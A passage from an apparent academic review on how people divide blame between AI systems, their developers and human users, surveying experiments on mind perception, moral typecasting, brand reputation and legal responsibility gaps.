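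McManus and colleagues found this pattern both when people rated degrees of blame and when they divided a total, so the format doesn't determine every result. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* similarly reports that when an AI system or robot was completely autonomous, rather than overseen by a supervisor, people held the supervisor less responsible and the other parties who could be liable under existing law more responsible.

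The path model explains this. Someone who only rides in a car can do little to prevent a crash, so the duty to prevent it seems to lie with whoever designed the driving system. Bigman and colleagues predicted absolution for "owners", which could mean both passengers and manufacturers. These findings suggest that the prediction may hold for passengers but not for manufacturers. In a lawsuit like the one over the Key Largo crash, fault could shift from the driver to the company if the car were more autonomous.

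*Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) also found evidence of a trade-off between blaming a human and blaming a machine. Its three studies, with 628 participants in total, used stories from areas such as automated driving, medicine and warfare, in which a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harm. In the first two studies, people put more blame on whichever party had broken a norm, and this effect was as strong for machines as for humans. In the third, more blame on one party meant less on the other.

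This compensation fits the zero-sum premise better than most of the other evidence. But the human in these studies acts alongside the machine, like a doctor who reads the same scan as a diagnostic program. If the program breaks a norm, the doctor may look better by comparison. Because the developer built the program, the same violation can also be evidence of bad design or testing, so it could increase the blame on the developer while reducing the blame on the doctor.

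### When an algorithm embarrasses a brand

Research on consumers suggests that blame can spread from a machine to its company. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, measured people's opinions of brands after an error by either an algorithm or a human. In a preliminary study, 403 adults rated a fictional investment company. They rated it more favourably when an algorithm had made a costly mistake than when a financial manager had (4.55 against 3.63). When there was no mistake, the difference was small and not significant.

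The effect also appeared in donations. Another 157 people read that an electronics company had offended customers with a fundraising advertisement whose slogan called Covid "the Chinese Virus". They could donate some of their $1.50 payment for the study to the World Health Organization through the company. On average, they gave 21 cents if told that an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if told that the company's managers had.

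A company therefore seems to gain when an algorithm makes the mistake instead of an employee. But Srinivasan and Abi attribute this to people seeing less agency in the algorithm, whereas Bigman and colleagues expected companies to benefit when machines seemed to have more agency. The two explanations imply opposite effects when an algorithm seems more human.

Srinivasan and Abi tested this with 372 people by calling the investment company's algorithm "Charles". The company's average score was 4.25 with the unnamed algorithm, 3.74 with Charles and 3.63 with a human manager, so naming the algorithm removed most of its advantage over a human. In an experiment with 310 people about offensive posts on Twitter, describing the algorithms as machine learning, or software that learns from data, had the same effect. Twitter scored 4.76 when participants read that ordinary algorithms were to blame,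 4.21 for machine-learning algorithms and 4.20 for employees.

The kind of task mattered too. Another 400 people read that a university had wrongly rejected Asian American applicants. When an algorithm was responsible, they thought worse of the university if the algorithm had misjudged the applicants' personalities (3.76) than if it had used incorrect test scores (4.46). When human staff were responsible, the task made no significant difference. People may object to a company giving an algorithm work that seems to need human judgment.

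Modern AI systems usually learn from data, often have names and do work that calls for judgment. If these results carry over to them, the accounting firm would get little sympathy for saying that its office agent deleted the florist's records. Customers would react much as if a clerk had done it, which resembles vicarious liability.

The evidence that agency explains these reactions is mixed. In a study of 251 people's reactions to a defect in Fiat Chrysler's cruise control, those who held the source of the error more responsible thought worse of the brand, as the researchers had predicted. But those who saw more agency in the source thought better of the brand when the analysis controlled for responsibility, and this association was larger. The name Charles also barely changed how far people thought the source of the error was human (4.26 against 4.15 on a seven-point scale), though it may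 have affected them in another way.

People can also dislike a brand without blaming it. A customer might stop using a bank that makes silly mistakes without thinking that it owes anyone compensation, and a juror might dislike a company but find that it met its legal duties. These studies are useful mainly because they show that a company's reputation can suffer when its machine seems more humanlike, so a company can't count on benefiting from blaming its machine.

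### What percentages and ratings can show

A study that uses percentages most closely matches the question on a verdict form, where each party's share affects how much it may have to pay. It also shows how a developer can pay less without persuading anyone that it behaved well.

In the Key Largo crash verdict, for example, the jury assigned 67% of the blame to George McGee and 33% to Tesla. Jurors would reach the same split if they rated McGee's blame at 6 and Tesla's at 3 and converted the ratings into shares. If they had rated McGee at 7 and Tesla still at 3, Tesla's share would have been 30%, saving the company about $2.1 million on Dillon Angulo's $70 million loss.

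Suppose the form had a line for Autopilot and the jurors rated it at 3, the same as Tesla, with McGee still at 6. McGee's share would be 50%, and Autopilot and Tesla would have 25% each. Tesla's part of Angulo's loss would fall from $23.1 million to $17.5 million, although the jurors blamed the company as much as before. Real forms have no such line, so the effect on a developer depends on how jurors reassign the machine's share. If they spread it among the remaining parties in proportion, McGee and Tesla return to 67% and 33%, the same shares as if the jurors had not blamed Autopilot.

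Separate ratings are closer to other decisions jurors make. Before dividing fault, they have to decide whether a company was at fault at all, or whether its product was defective. Punitive damages also depend on how badly a company behaved, not on how jurors divide fault, and in the Florida case they were several times Tesla's share of the compensation. If blaming the machine lowered a developer's share of fault by 15 percentage points but left jurors just as angry with the developer, it would do little to reduce punitive damages.

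Both formats matter to a developer, because percentages can't show whether people think better of the company and ratings can't show how people would divide a loss when they have to choose. To test whether perceived agency changes both people's opinion of the company and how they divide the loss, researchers could vary the AI's apparent agency and ask the same participants for ratings and percentages, in random order. If the developer's blame rating stayed level while its percentage fell, its gain would come from the response format. If both fell, people would be blaming the developer less because they blamed its machine.

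## Does it matter that the machine seems unable to feel?

Gray and his colleagues' account is about machines that seem to act but not to feel. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that people see AI systems in general this way, with a moderate amount of agency and little experience. Most of the evidence on blame so far concerns machines' apparent ability to act. It is less clear whether people would blame the office agent differently if they thought it could suffer.

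### Two opposite forecasts

Moral typecasting implies that people will blame a machine more if it seems unable to feel, because they won't pity it as a victim. If blame is also zero-sum, blaming the machine more would mean blaming its developer less.

The opposite forecast, that people will blame a program more if it seems able to feel, starts from the purpose of blame. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) discusses the philosophical view that blame is a message to which the wrongdoer should respond by feeling guilty and making amends. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) summarises a related argument by the philosopher Robert Sparrow: nobody can be morally responsible unless others can punish them, punishment involves suffering, and machines cannot suffer. Both arguments imply that the office agent is a poor target for blame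 and that a program that seemed capable of guilt or pain would be a better one.

These arguments are about whom people ought to blame, so they predict behaviour only if ordinary people reason the same way. The path model suggests that they don't, and that feeling matters only if it impairs the wrongdoer's control. Both predictions could also be right, with sympathy lowering blame by as much as the prospect of remorse raises it. An experiment that found no difference would therefore not prove that feeling is irrelevant.

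### Leniency towards victims and hotel robots

In experiments published in 2011, Gray and Wegner found that people blamed a wrongdoer less if he had been a victim in the past, but past heroism did not reduce blame in the same way. Typecasting explains this well, because people still see a hero as an agent but come to see a victim as a patient. The Jury Expert (2011), a magazine for trial consultants, applied the idea to Lyle and Erik Menendez, brothers who killed their wealthy parents. It argued that presenting them as victims of an abusive father and an overbearing mother helped them avoid the death penalty. The jury still convicted them of first-degree murder, so any sympathy affected their punishment and not the verdict.

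This evidence doesn't transfer easily to machines. Heroes and victims can both feel, and they differ only in what has happened to them. People may also think that someone with a history of abuse has less control over their behaviour, which on Alicke's account would reduce blame without any typecasting. The experiments are evidence that people are lenient towards those who have suffered, but they don't show that people blame something more because it cannot suffer.

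Research on service robots addresses this question more directly. In *Robots at Work* (2021), Yam, Bigman and colleagues report a field study in the world's first hotel staffed by robots. Guests were generally more satisfied when the robots seemed more humanlike. Perceived experience, or the ability to feel, statistically accounted for this, but perceived agency did not. When the service went wrong, satisfaction fell less among guests who thought the robots could feel. They found the same pattern in a laboratory experiment with a service robot.

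This is what typecasting would predict, but Yam and colleagues measured satisfaction, not blame. A guest can find a clumsy robot endearing and still want a refund from the hotel. Guests who already like the robots may also be more likely to see feelings in them and to forgive them. Hotel mistakes are minor compared with a lost business or a death, and people may be less forgiving when the robot has power over them. According to a Society for Personality and Social Psychology article on Yam's research, people see robots as friends when the robots serve them and as threats when the robots can criticise or replace them. The article cites an experiment in which workers were more spiteful towards robot supervisors that seemed more human.

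### Punishing something that cannot suffer

People show some interest in punishing machines, even though machines seem unable to suffer. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked 3,315 US residents about harm that an AI program, a robot or a person had caused in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants gave the machines an average of 1.42 for deserved punishment and the people 2.41. They rated the machines as barely aware of what they had done, with an average of 0.54 compared with 1.92 for the people.

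People who read about a machine had already rated whether punishing it would work. On a scale from −2 to 2, they tended to deny that punishment would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from offending again (−0.75), but thought the machine could learn from its mistakes (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), without which a machine could not pay a fine or compensate anyone.

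So people can want to punish a machine while doubting that punishment would achieve its aims. That counts against the strong version of the poor-target argument, in which people do not want to punish something that cannot suffer. The results still fit a weaker version, in which such doubts only reduce the desire to punish, because participants who thought punishment would achieve retribution tended to want more of it (r = 0.28), as did those who thought it would deter (r = 0.34). Lima and colleagues suggest that people may mainly want the machine to reform, but their data give this little support, since belief that punishment would reform the machine was unrelated to the desire to punish it (r = −0.02). Participants also disagreed more than the averages show, and many wanted no punishment for the machine at all. Because the survey measured whether people saw the machine as aware, not whether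 they thought it could feel pain or fear, it cannot show whether seeing more feeling in a machine would raise or lower the desire to punish it.

*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of a common fund. Participants gave up some of their own reward to punish the computer by leaving it with less, although they later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. What people say about the point of punishing a machine may therefore poorly predict what they do when they are angry.

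Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, varied the emotion a robot displayed. In the first of three studies, 108 Americans watched videos in which Nao, a small humanoid robot, described a runaway trolley heading for four people. Nao could have saved them by flipping a switch, which would have killed one other person, but it did not. Lee and colleagues chose this ending because people expect a robot to save the larger number. Nao then admitted that it had done wrong, either with or without displaying emotion.

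In this study and a second one online, the desire to punish the robot was tied more to its apparent lack of emotion than to its apparent agency. These results favour typecasting, at least for punishment. However, a robot that confesses with emotion also seems sorry, and people are usually lenient towards wrongdoers who are sorry, so participants may have been responding to the apology rather than to the capacity for feeling. In the third study, which used a humanoid robot in a laboratory, participants were unwilling to blame or punish it. This suggests that the desire to punish is weaker face to face, although jurors would normally learn about an AI system from witnesses and documents, which is more like watching a video.

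Studies disagree on whether perceived experience, meaning how much people think a machine can feel, correlates with how much they blame it. Dawtry and Callan detected no role for perceived experience in how much people blamed robots. In Joo's first study, perceived experience predicted the AI's share of responsibility more strongly than perceived agency did.

### Separating agency from feeling

Experiments could settle the disagreement, but the usual way of making a machine seem to have a mind changes its perceived agency and its perceived experience together. *Mind in the Machine* (2018) notes that people see more of both in a robot with a face than in one without. In the paper's own experiment, a robot that recommended choices to people displayed either more of both or less of both. Joo's "Tony" also combined the two, since he could make intentional decisions and was fun-loving.

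The overall change in blame doesn't show how perceived agency and perceived experience each affected it. Typecasting implies that perceived agency raises blame on a machine and perceived experience lowers it. Suppose each extra point of either changes blame by half a point. A face that adds one point to each would leave blame unchanged, and a researcher might conclude that mind perception has no effect on blame. If the face added two points of agency and one of experience, blame would rise by half a point, and the researcher might not notice that perceived experience had offset part of the increase from agency.

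A two-by-two experiment would separate them. Each participant would read one of four versions of the florist's story, all with the same deletion and loss.

| | The program runs a fixed clean-up routine | The program compares options and chooses deletion |
|---|---|---|
| **It cannot feel anything** | Low agency, low experience | High agency, low experience |
| **It can feel pain and pleasure** | Low agency, high experience | High agency, high experience |

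People tend to see current AI systems like the program in the top right version, which plans but cannot feel. The program in the version below it plans and can feel, so comparing the two tests whether the ability to feel changes blame. Typecasting implies more blame for the program that cannot feel, the poor-target argument implies less, and the path model implies no difference.

To test shielding, the researchers would also ask how much blame the developer deserves, keeping the developer's precautions the same in all four versions. If the developer got less blame whenever the program made its own plans, whether or not it could feel, agency alone would explain the drop, and "without experience" could be cut from the claim. If the developer's blame fell only in the top right version, where the program made its own plans but could not feel, the combination would matter.

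Any feelings the program is described as having should be unrelated to the deletion, because a program that panicked would have an excuse and one that felt guilty would seem remorseful. The researchers would also have to check that describing pain and pleasure had not made the program seem cleverer. Calling it "conscious" would spoil the design, because consciousness correlated almost equally with both dimensions in the 2007 survey. The experiment would need nearly 1,600 people in total, since the standard formula requires about 390 per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two versions.

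Kneer and Stuart's potato-farm experiment covered only part of this design, because it had no simple robot with emotions. In that experiment, the robot's emotions made no significant difference to how much participants blamed it.

### When nobody deserves the blame

Philosophers have asked what should happen if neither the machine nor its makers deserve blame. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that makers cannot control machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. In one example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop and, Matthias suggests, could not have foreseen it, while the parents only switched on a toy. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works and not a sign of bad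 programming.

In a footnote about a similar case, a lift that learns, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the product without properly advertising its dangers. He calls this a different point, but it may be the most important one for liability. Although the manufacturer cannot predict everything the robot pet will learn, it can predict that a heavy machine experimenting with its gait near children might hit one of them. On the path model, being able to predict this is enough for blame if the manufacturer could have limited the pet's speed.

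In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher moved the argument from responsibility to punishment. People who suffer harm want to find a culprit who deserves punishment. Robots will cause more harm as they do more work, but they probably lack the beliefs, intentions and moral understanding that would make them deserve punishment. Their makers may not deserve it either if they neither intended the harm nor acted recklessly, and in a large team each person's share of the blame may be tiny. Danaher calls the difference between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves a retribution gap.

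People might fill this gap by punishing the robot, as Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a British sitcom, thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher replies that they would be fooling themselves. He also warns that a company might design a robot to attract blame so that the company could avoid it, which is close to what Bigman and colleagues predict.

Matthias is concerned with control, and Danaher with what the robot and its makers knew and intended, so neither argument depends mainly on feeling. A robot that felt pain but had no idea of right and wrong would be like a dog, which can suffer but does not deserve retribution. Feeling is essential only to Sparrow's argument that machines cannot be responsible because they cannot suffer punishment.

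Kneer and Christen tested how people respond to a case like one of Sparrow's. Their 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, read that a general sent an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot bombed surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was either a man or an AI system able to make its own decisions. Participants held the AI less morally responsible than the man, but its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and near it in Japan. Few people seem to share the view of some philosophers that the idea of a responsible machine is absurd.

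Participants also held the general more responsible when the pilot was a machine, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations depending on the country. The average for general and pilot together did not differ significantly between the human-pilot and machine-pilot versions. People seem to have shifted the blame they withheld from the machine to the general. These results contradict a passage in Kneer and Christen's discussion, which says people partly excuse commanders who work with machines instead of humans.

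This is evidence against shielding when the alternative to the machine is a human subordinate. It can't show that EMEX2's lack of feeling was the reason, because a machine differs from a human in many other ways. The general was also a deployer, not a developer, and participants may have thought it reckless to send an autonomous weapon into battle. But Kneer and Christen also cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people in charge escaped more punishment by delegating to machines than to humans.

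### Responsibility without feeling

According to Gogoshin, a machine without feelings can be responsible. People cannot see one another's motives, so in practice they judge behaviour. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment stings, and the man may keep his next promise only to avoid another scolding. His friends will be satisfied whatever his motive. Gogoshin argues that if holding people responsible requires and teaches no more than reliable good behaviour, a robot that reliably follows moral rules meets the same standard.

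One objection is that resentment works on the man because it hurts. Gogoshin answers that humans need this sensitivity to learn to behave, but a robot could behave well by design, or adjust its behaviour in response to criticism, without feeling anything. On this view, the office agent could be responsible for the deletion if it normally followed the rules for handling clients' files. If it deleted files constantly, it would lack the ability that makes an agent responsible, and people would have to hold whoever put it to work responsible instead.

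Gogoshin concedes that being responsible is different from being worth blaming. A robot cannot feel guilty, and forgiving it would mean little, so blaming it may create a "blame vacuum" and encourage people to find a scapegoat. In *Robots to Blame?* (2020), Dina Babushkina goes further and argues that blaming robots is morally wrong. Gogoshin proposes institutions that would take responsibility for wrongdoers who can't make amends, including some humans, and help the people those wrongdoers have harmed.

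### Who answers in the machine's place

Victims can still be compensated when there is a retribution gap. Danaher thinks they could be compensated through strict liability, vicarious liability or public insurance funds, even for harm that nobody could have foreseen. If the florist wants her losses covered, the law can make the accounting firm or the developer pay without deciding that either deserves punishment. The public may accept this, since in an earlier survey that Nguyen and colleagues describe, people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines and expected developers to pay more.

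Punishment is harder to transfer. *'Hard AI Crime'*, an article on criminal law, describes two unpleasant options for legislators. They could relax the moral requirements for criminal responsibility so that courts could convict AI systems and their innocent users, or they could accept that nobody will be punished and rely on civil and administrative penalties that may be too small to deter a profitable crime.

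Danaher considers holding a technology company's senior managers responsible for its robots, as the military holds commanders responsible for their troops. He cites the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Allies executed for his troops' war crimes in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita allegedly did not know about the crimes. Many people consider the verdict unjust, and a strict rule for managers could lead to similar verdicts. But punishing only the company might not satisfy people. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers punished as well as their banks.

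Jurors in a civil case who are angry at a machine can punish a company instead by awarding punitive damages, though they are supposed to do so only for the company's own bad conduct. If Alicke is right that people interpret evidence to fit their anger, jurors who can't make a program suffer may judge its developer's conduct more harshly than they otherwise would, and the developer would then pay more because the machine can't feel. Kneer and Christen's result for the general is consistent with this, although participants in that experiment didn't award damages.

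Even a large award may not satisfy the victim. Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap" between the punishment the public wants for an AI system and what the law provides. They quote the legal scholar Christina Mulligan's argument that victims cannot simply choose to get satisfaction from someone other than "the apparent cause of their suffering". Lima and colleagues propose testing whether punishing a manufacturer reduces people's desire to punish its machine. If it doesn't, the florist could be paid in full by the developer and still feel that the machine had escaped the punishment it deserved.

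## Do assumptions drawn from human minds hold for machines?

Gray and colleagues based their account mostly on how people judge other people. Applying it to the office agent requires four assumptions: that perceived minds differ in only two ways, that people see much the same mind in all machines, that each harm is caused by one agent, and that how much mind people see in a machine depends on the machine, not its seller.

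### Are two dimensions enough?

Only one of the 13 characters in the 2007 survey was a machine, so the survey's two dimensions mainly describe how people, animals and God differ. Respondents compared the characters on one capacity at a time, such as pain, and never had to consider whether a character that can feel pain can also feel fear. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argue that this format shows how people compare beings, but not which mental capacities they think belong together.

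They turned the format round, so that each participant rated one character on 40 capacities, from 0 (not at all capable) to 6 (highly capable). In their first study, 200 people rated a beetle and 205 rated a robot. People disagree about what beetles and robots can do, and those disagreements reveal which capacities they grant or deny as a set. The researchers found the same three sets in this study and three more:

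- **Body:** hunger, pain, tiredness and fear, along with free will and intentions.
- **Heart:** guilt, pride and embarrassment, along with self-restraint and telling right from wrong.
- **Mind:** seeing, hearing and remembering, along with making choices and working towards a goal.

When Weisman and colleagues went back to the 2007 format, they found two dimensions again, whether they used the original 18 capacities or their own 40, so the longer list doesn't explain the third dimension.

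The choice of characters also shapes the result, because a factor analysis can only pick up differences that are in the data. A survey about adults and rocks would produce a single dimension, since adults have every capacity and rocks have none. Adding infants, who feel but can't plan, would split it in two. When Weisman and colleagues asked participants to rate only beetles and robots, doing computations correlated −0.73 with the body dimension, because robots compute and don't get hungry. With 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult, computing was most closely associated with the heart dimension (0.51), presumably because people can both do sums and feel guilty.

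The important result for blame is that the capacities making up agency split into two groups. Of the seven that defined it in 2007, remembering, communicating and working towards a goal went with mind, while telling right from wrong, self-restraint and understanding other people's feelings went with heart. Participants largely denied that a robot could tell right from wrong but readily accepted that it could see things. The florist could similarly think that the office agent is good at planning but has no conscience. A single agency score would average these two judgements and hide the second, which matters most for responsibility.

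Perception causes a similar problem. The 2007 survey had no questions about seeing or hearing, which Weisman and colleagues count as kinds of experience. A juror who believes a car saw a pedestrian has a reason to blame the car, even if the juror thinks it feels no pain.

A defender of the two dimensions can reply that people use both schemes. Weisman and colleagues themselves suggest that agency and experience may help people compare beings, while body, heart and mind help them work out what one being can do. Dividing blame between a program and a company involves comparing beings, so two dimensions may be enough for it. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, also found two dimensions, emotion and intelligence, using a method that doesn't ask whether a robot gets hungry. *Subjective Experience in AI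 Systems* (2025) notes that other researchers have found fewer or more dimensions. The reply supports using the two dimensions as a rough guide, but it doesn't show that people who think a robot can plan also think it has a conscience.

### From a robot vacuum to a self-driving car

Bigman and colleagues wrote about robots in general, and most experiments on blame describe a single machine. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ali Ladak and colleagues compared 14 real AI systems with 12 other entities, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Each of 975 US participants saw 13 of the 26, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, and rated them from 0 to 100.

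| What participants rated | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 22 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 39 (Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy) | 94 |
| Experience | 5 (Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner) | 17 (Jennie) | 97 |
| Moral agency | 23 (Roomba) | 55 (Tesla Full Self-Driving car) | 94 |
| Moral patiency | 18 (Roomba) | 36 (Jennie) | 95 |

Participants perceived the machines' minds as fairly similar, giving all of them more agency than a rock and far less experience than an ant. But ratings of moral agency varied widely. Participants rated the Roomba about the same as a crab, ChatGPT as a cat, and the Tesla as a chimpanzee.

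The systems also ranked differently on moral agency than on agency. Cicero scored highest on agency, but on moral agency it scored significantly higher than only two systems, the Roomba and the chess program AlphaZero. AgentGPT, the system most like the florist's office agent, breaks an instruction into smaller tasks and carries them out. Participants saw more agency in it than in ChatGPT, but less moral agency than in Replika and Wysa, chatbots for companionship and mental health. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may be responding to the harm a system could do, since a car can kill and a chatbot can damage someone's mental health, while a board-game program can do little harm. Bigman and colleagues expected this effect of harm, but they also expected responsibility to follow perceived mental ability, and Cicero's scores don't fit that second expectation.

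One of the two questions about moral agency may have exaggerated the car's lead. It asked how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and some participants may have been thinking of the people who put the car on the road. Ladak and colleagues say a supplementary analysis made this unlikely, but they did not ask about developers. They warn that blaming such a car could deflect responsibility from its creators, a possible consequence of their results that they did not measure.

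Ladak and colleagues' results fit poorly with the usual pairing of agency with responsibility and experience with protection. Among the AI systems, ten extra points of perceived agency went with 2.8 more points of moral agency, and ten extra points of perceived experience went with 2.6 more. The two figures are further apart in a second analysis that included the other entities, where they work out at 3.6 and 1.0 for AI systems. In both analyses, though, machines seen as feeling more were also seen as having more moral agency, which is the opposite of what typecasting implies. These are correlations, and participants impressed by a particular machine may have rated it higher on everything.

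Experiments can test more directly whether seeing agency in a machine changes how much feeling people see in it. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) described a fictional assistant called Corion to participants. In the first of four experiments, with 254 people, Corion either acted independently and set its own goals or could not turn itself on. In the second, with 256 people, it either had sensations and moods or had none.

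Describing Corion as autonomous also made it seem more sentient, and describing it as sentient made it seem more autonomous. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the autonomous Corion about 30 points more sentient than the other version, although they had read nothing about its feelings. Those who read that Corion was sentient rated it about 37 points more autonomous. People apparently don't assume by default that a machine can act but not feel. Unless they are told otherwise, making it seem more independent also makes it seem more able to feel.

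In the other two experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, Pauketat and colleagues described autonomy and sentience in all four combinations. Describing one capacity then had a much smaller effect on how people perceived the other, though the effect didn't disappear. Participants could therefore imagine a machine that acts without feeling when the description was explicit. Across all four experiments, sentience had a larger average effect on people's reactions than autonomy did (0.90 standard deviations against 0.70), but autonomy more consistently made AI seem threatening.

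This is nearly the two-by-two experiment that would separate agency from feeling. Participants read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, but they were not asked the crucial question of whether Corion or its developer deserved the blame.

The results also don't fit a simple version of typecasting, because participants in the first experiment who read about the autonomous Corion were more inclined to say that AI systems deserve good treatment. A defender of typecasting could answer that the theory concerns moral deeds, and Corion had done nothing good or bad. Corion's unfair boss may also have made it look like a victim in every version.

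### When the maker cannot feel either

When an AI system causes harm, there are usually several possible agents. The florist could even divide the program into parts, as in Carro and Lagnado's version, which has a separate language model and tool. The dyadic account allows for groups of agents, but it needs some way to predict which agent people will choose. A lack of feeling can't predict that choice if the machine and its maker both seem unable to feel.

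People tend to see companies as agents that cannot feel. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural sentences sounded, from 1 (weird) to 7 (natural). Sytsma and Machery report in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* that a sentence saying Acme Corp. intended to release a new product scored 6.6, while one saying it was feeling excruciating pain scored 2.7. A sentence saying Acme "regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, but one saying it "is feeling regret" scored 2.8.

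Sytsma and Machery repeated the main comparison with 51 students and found a similar gap. They doubt that it shows what people think about consciousness, because companies also can't do most of the things that express feelings, such as smiling or crying. Another group of students found it just as odd to say that Acme was eating a burrito (1.2). This is a good objection to Knobe and Prinz's conclusion about consciousness, but it makes little difference here, because people don't readily describe a company as being in pain, whatever the reason.

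In four experiments reported in *Corporations are Cyborgs*, Rai and Diermeier (2015) found that participants thought companies could have intentions but could not feel pain. Participants were angry at companies that did wrong but had little sympathy for companies that were victims, and the perceived lack of feeling statistically accounted for the lack of sympathy.

If typecasting is right, this apparent lack of feeling gives the florist the same reason to blame the developer as to blame the office agent. Perceived agency would not reduce the developer's blame either, since participants in Ladak and colleagues' study gave the corporation much more agency and moral agency than any of the 14 AI systems. Under the dyadic account, the company should therefore usually seem more to blame than the AI. That agrees with the factory-robot experiments, in which developers got the most blame.

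The best reply comes from Kurt Gray's own later work. In *Do Companies Think and Feel?*, Tang and Gray argue that earlier researchers mostly asked about profit-making corporations, and that people judge an organisation's mind by its members and goals. When an organisation's members and goals both suggested feeling, participants thought it could feel as much as a person. When such organisations did something wrong, their apologies seemed more sincere and they received more forgiveness. Rai and Diermeier likewise found that the lack of sympathy disappeared when they made Google seem more human, or when the participants were senior executives.

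People therefore don't always see the same kind of mind in a company and its machine. The florist may see the accounting firm as a few anxious people she has known for years, but know the developer only by its logo. If so, typecasting would predict that she is lenient towards the firm, and its employees' feelings would explain this better than anything about the program. A developer could seek the same leniency by putting its engineers in front of the public. This is an inference, because none of these experiments included a company and its AI system in the same story.

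Waytz and Young (2011), in *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off*, found that the more mind people saw in a group, the less they saw in its individual members. If people think of a program as a member of the company that runs it, seeing the company as a single mind could make the program look more like the company's tool. If they think of the program as an outsider, the finding has no bearing on who should take the blame. The study looked at groups of people, so it is unknown whether the finding extends to machines.

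### A mind that the seller helps to create

A developer decides what its AI system is called, how it talks and what the advertisements promise. These choices may affect how much the system looks like an agent, a perception that could later reduce the developer's share of the blame. The dyadic account can obscure this influence by making perceived mind sound like a property of the machine.

There is good evidence for the first step, that the way an AI system is presented affects how people perceive it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people videos, each under five minutes long, about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and a third presented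 them as companions. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. A fourth group saw no video.

The 470 participants then rated how far these models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Those who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos made no difference to these ratings, which suggests that it is easier to persuade people to see more of a mind in a chatbot than to see less. Chen and colleagues got the same results from 604 people nine months later. Their participants already knew that chatbots existed and could have tried one, so the videos were not simply giving them their first idea of what a chatbot is.

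How an AI product is described may matter less once people use it. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited 46 people in places such as shopping venues and a museum to chat for 15 minutes with "Jackie", a companion on the Replika app. Half first read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", and the other half read that it had no mind or emotion behind its warmth. On a seven-point scale, perceived experience rose by 0.11 in the first group and fell by 0.22 in the second. Perceived agency rose by 0.52 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, but a study this small would probably detect only a large effect.

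A product's behaviour also affects how much of a mind people see in it. Ladak and colleagues describe research in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its answers to three short prompts. The developer controls much of that behaviour too, though users of companion apps can often choose a chatbot's personality. If such a chatbot harmed its user, others might blame an apparent mind that the user had helped to create.

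The evidence is much weaker for the second step, in which this perception reduces blame on the developer. Joo's "Tony" is the closest test, and the drop in the company's share of blame there was fragile. Nobody has traced how a company's real marketing affects people's view of its product and, in turn, the company's liability.

The evidence that developers intend to avoid blame is weaker still. Bigman and colleagues and Danaher raise reasonable worries about what a company could do, but researchers chose the names and descriptions in the experiments, so the results don't show what companies intend. Developers have simpler reasons to give a product a friendly voice, since customers may enjoy using it and come back. Showing that a developer was trying to avoid blame would require evidence of its reasons, such as internal documents.

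A humanlike or impressive image can also work against the company. Twitter lost the benefit of blaming an algorithm when Srinivasan and Abi described the algorithm as machine learning, and the victims' lawyers in the Key Largo case used the name Autopilot against Tesla. A developer that advertises its office agent as a trustworthy colleague may make the program look more responsible, but may also give the florist a reason to say the advertisement misled the accounting firm. Ladak and colleagues advise designers not to make systems too humanlike where mistakes could do serious harm, and to be clear about what the systems can and can't do. Under the path model, a developer that ignored this advice could deserve more blame.

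### What remains of the predictions

The prediction that a machine gets more blame when it seems to have more agency holds only for some kinds of agency. Cicero's scores suggest that skill at planning isn't enough, and the potato-farm experiments suggest that blame depends on knowledge of the danger instead.

Dyadic completion, the idea that people look for a culprit where there is serious harm, needs a similar change. The high moral agency people attributed to the Tesla fits this idea, but they did not think it planned better than Cicero. Harm may make a machine seem more responsible without making it seem more capable, so a test that measures only planning and self-control could miss the effect.

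The prediction about feeling needs the most revision. People may have no sympathy for a program that can't suffer, but they often have none for a company either, so a lack of sympathy can't explain why blame would move from the company to the program. Researchers should compare how much feeling people see in the program with how much they see in each company involved. They should also allow for the possibility that people hold a machine more responsible when it seems to feel, as the correlations among the 14 AI systems suggest.

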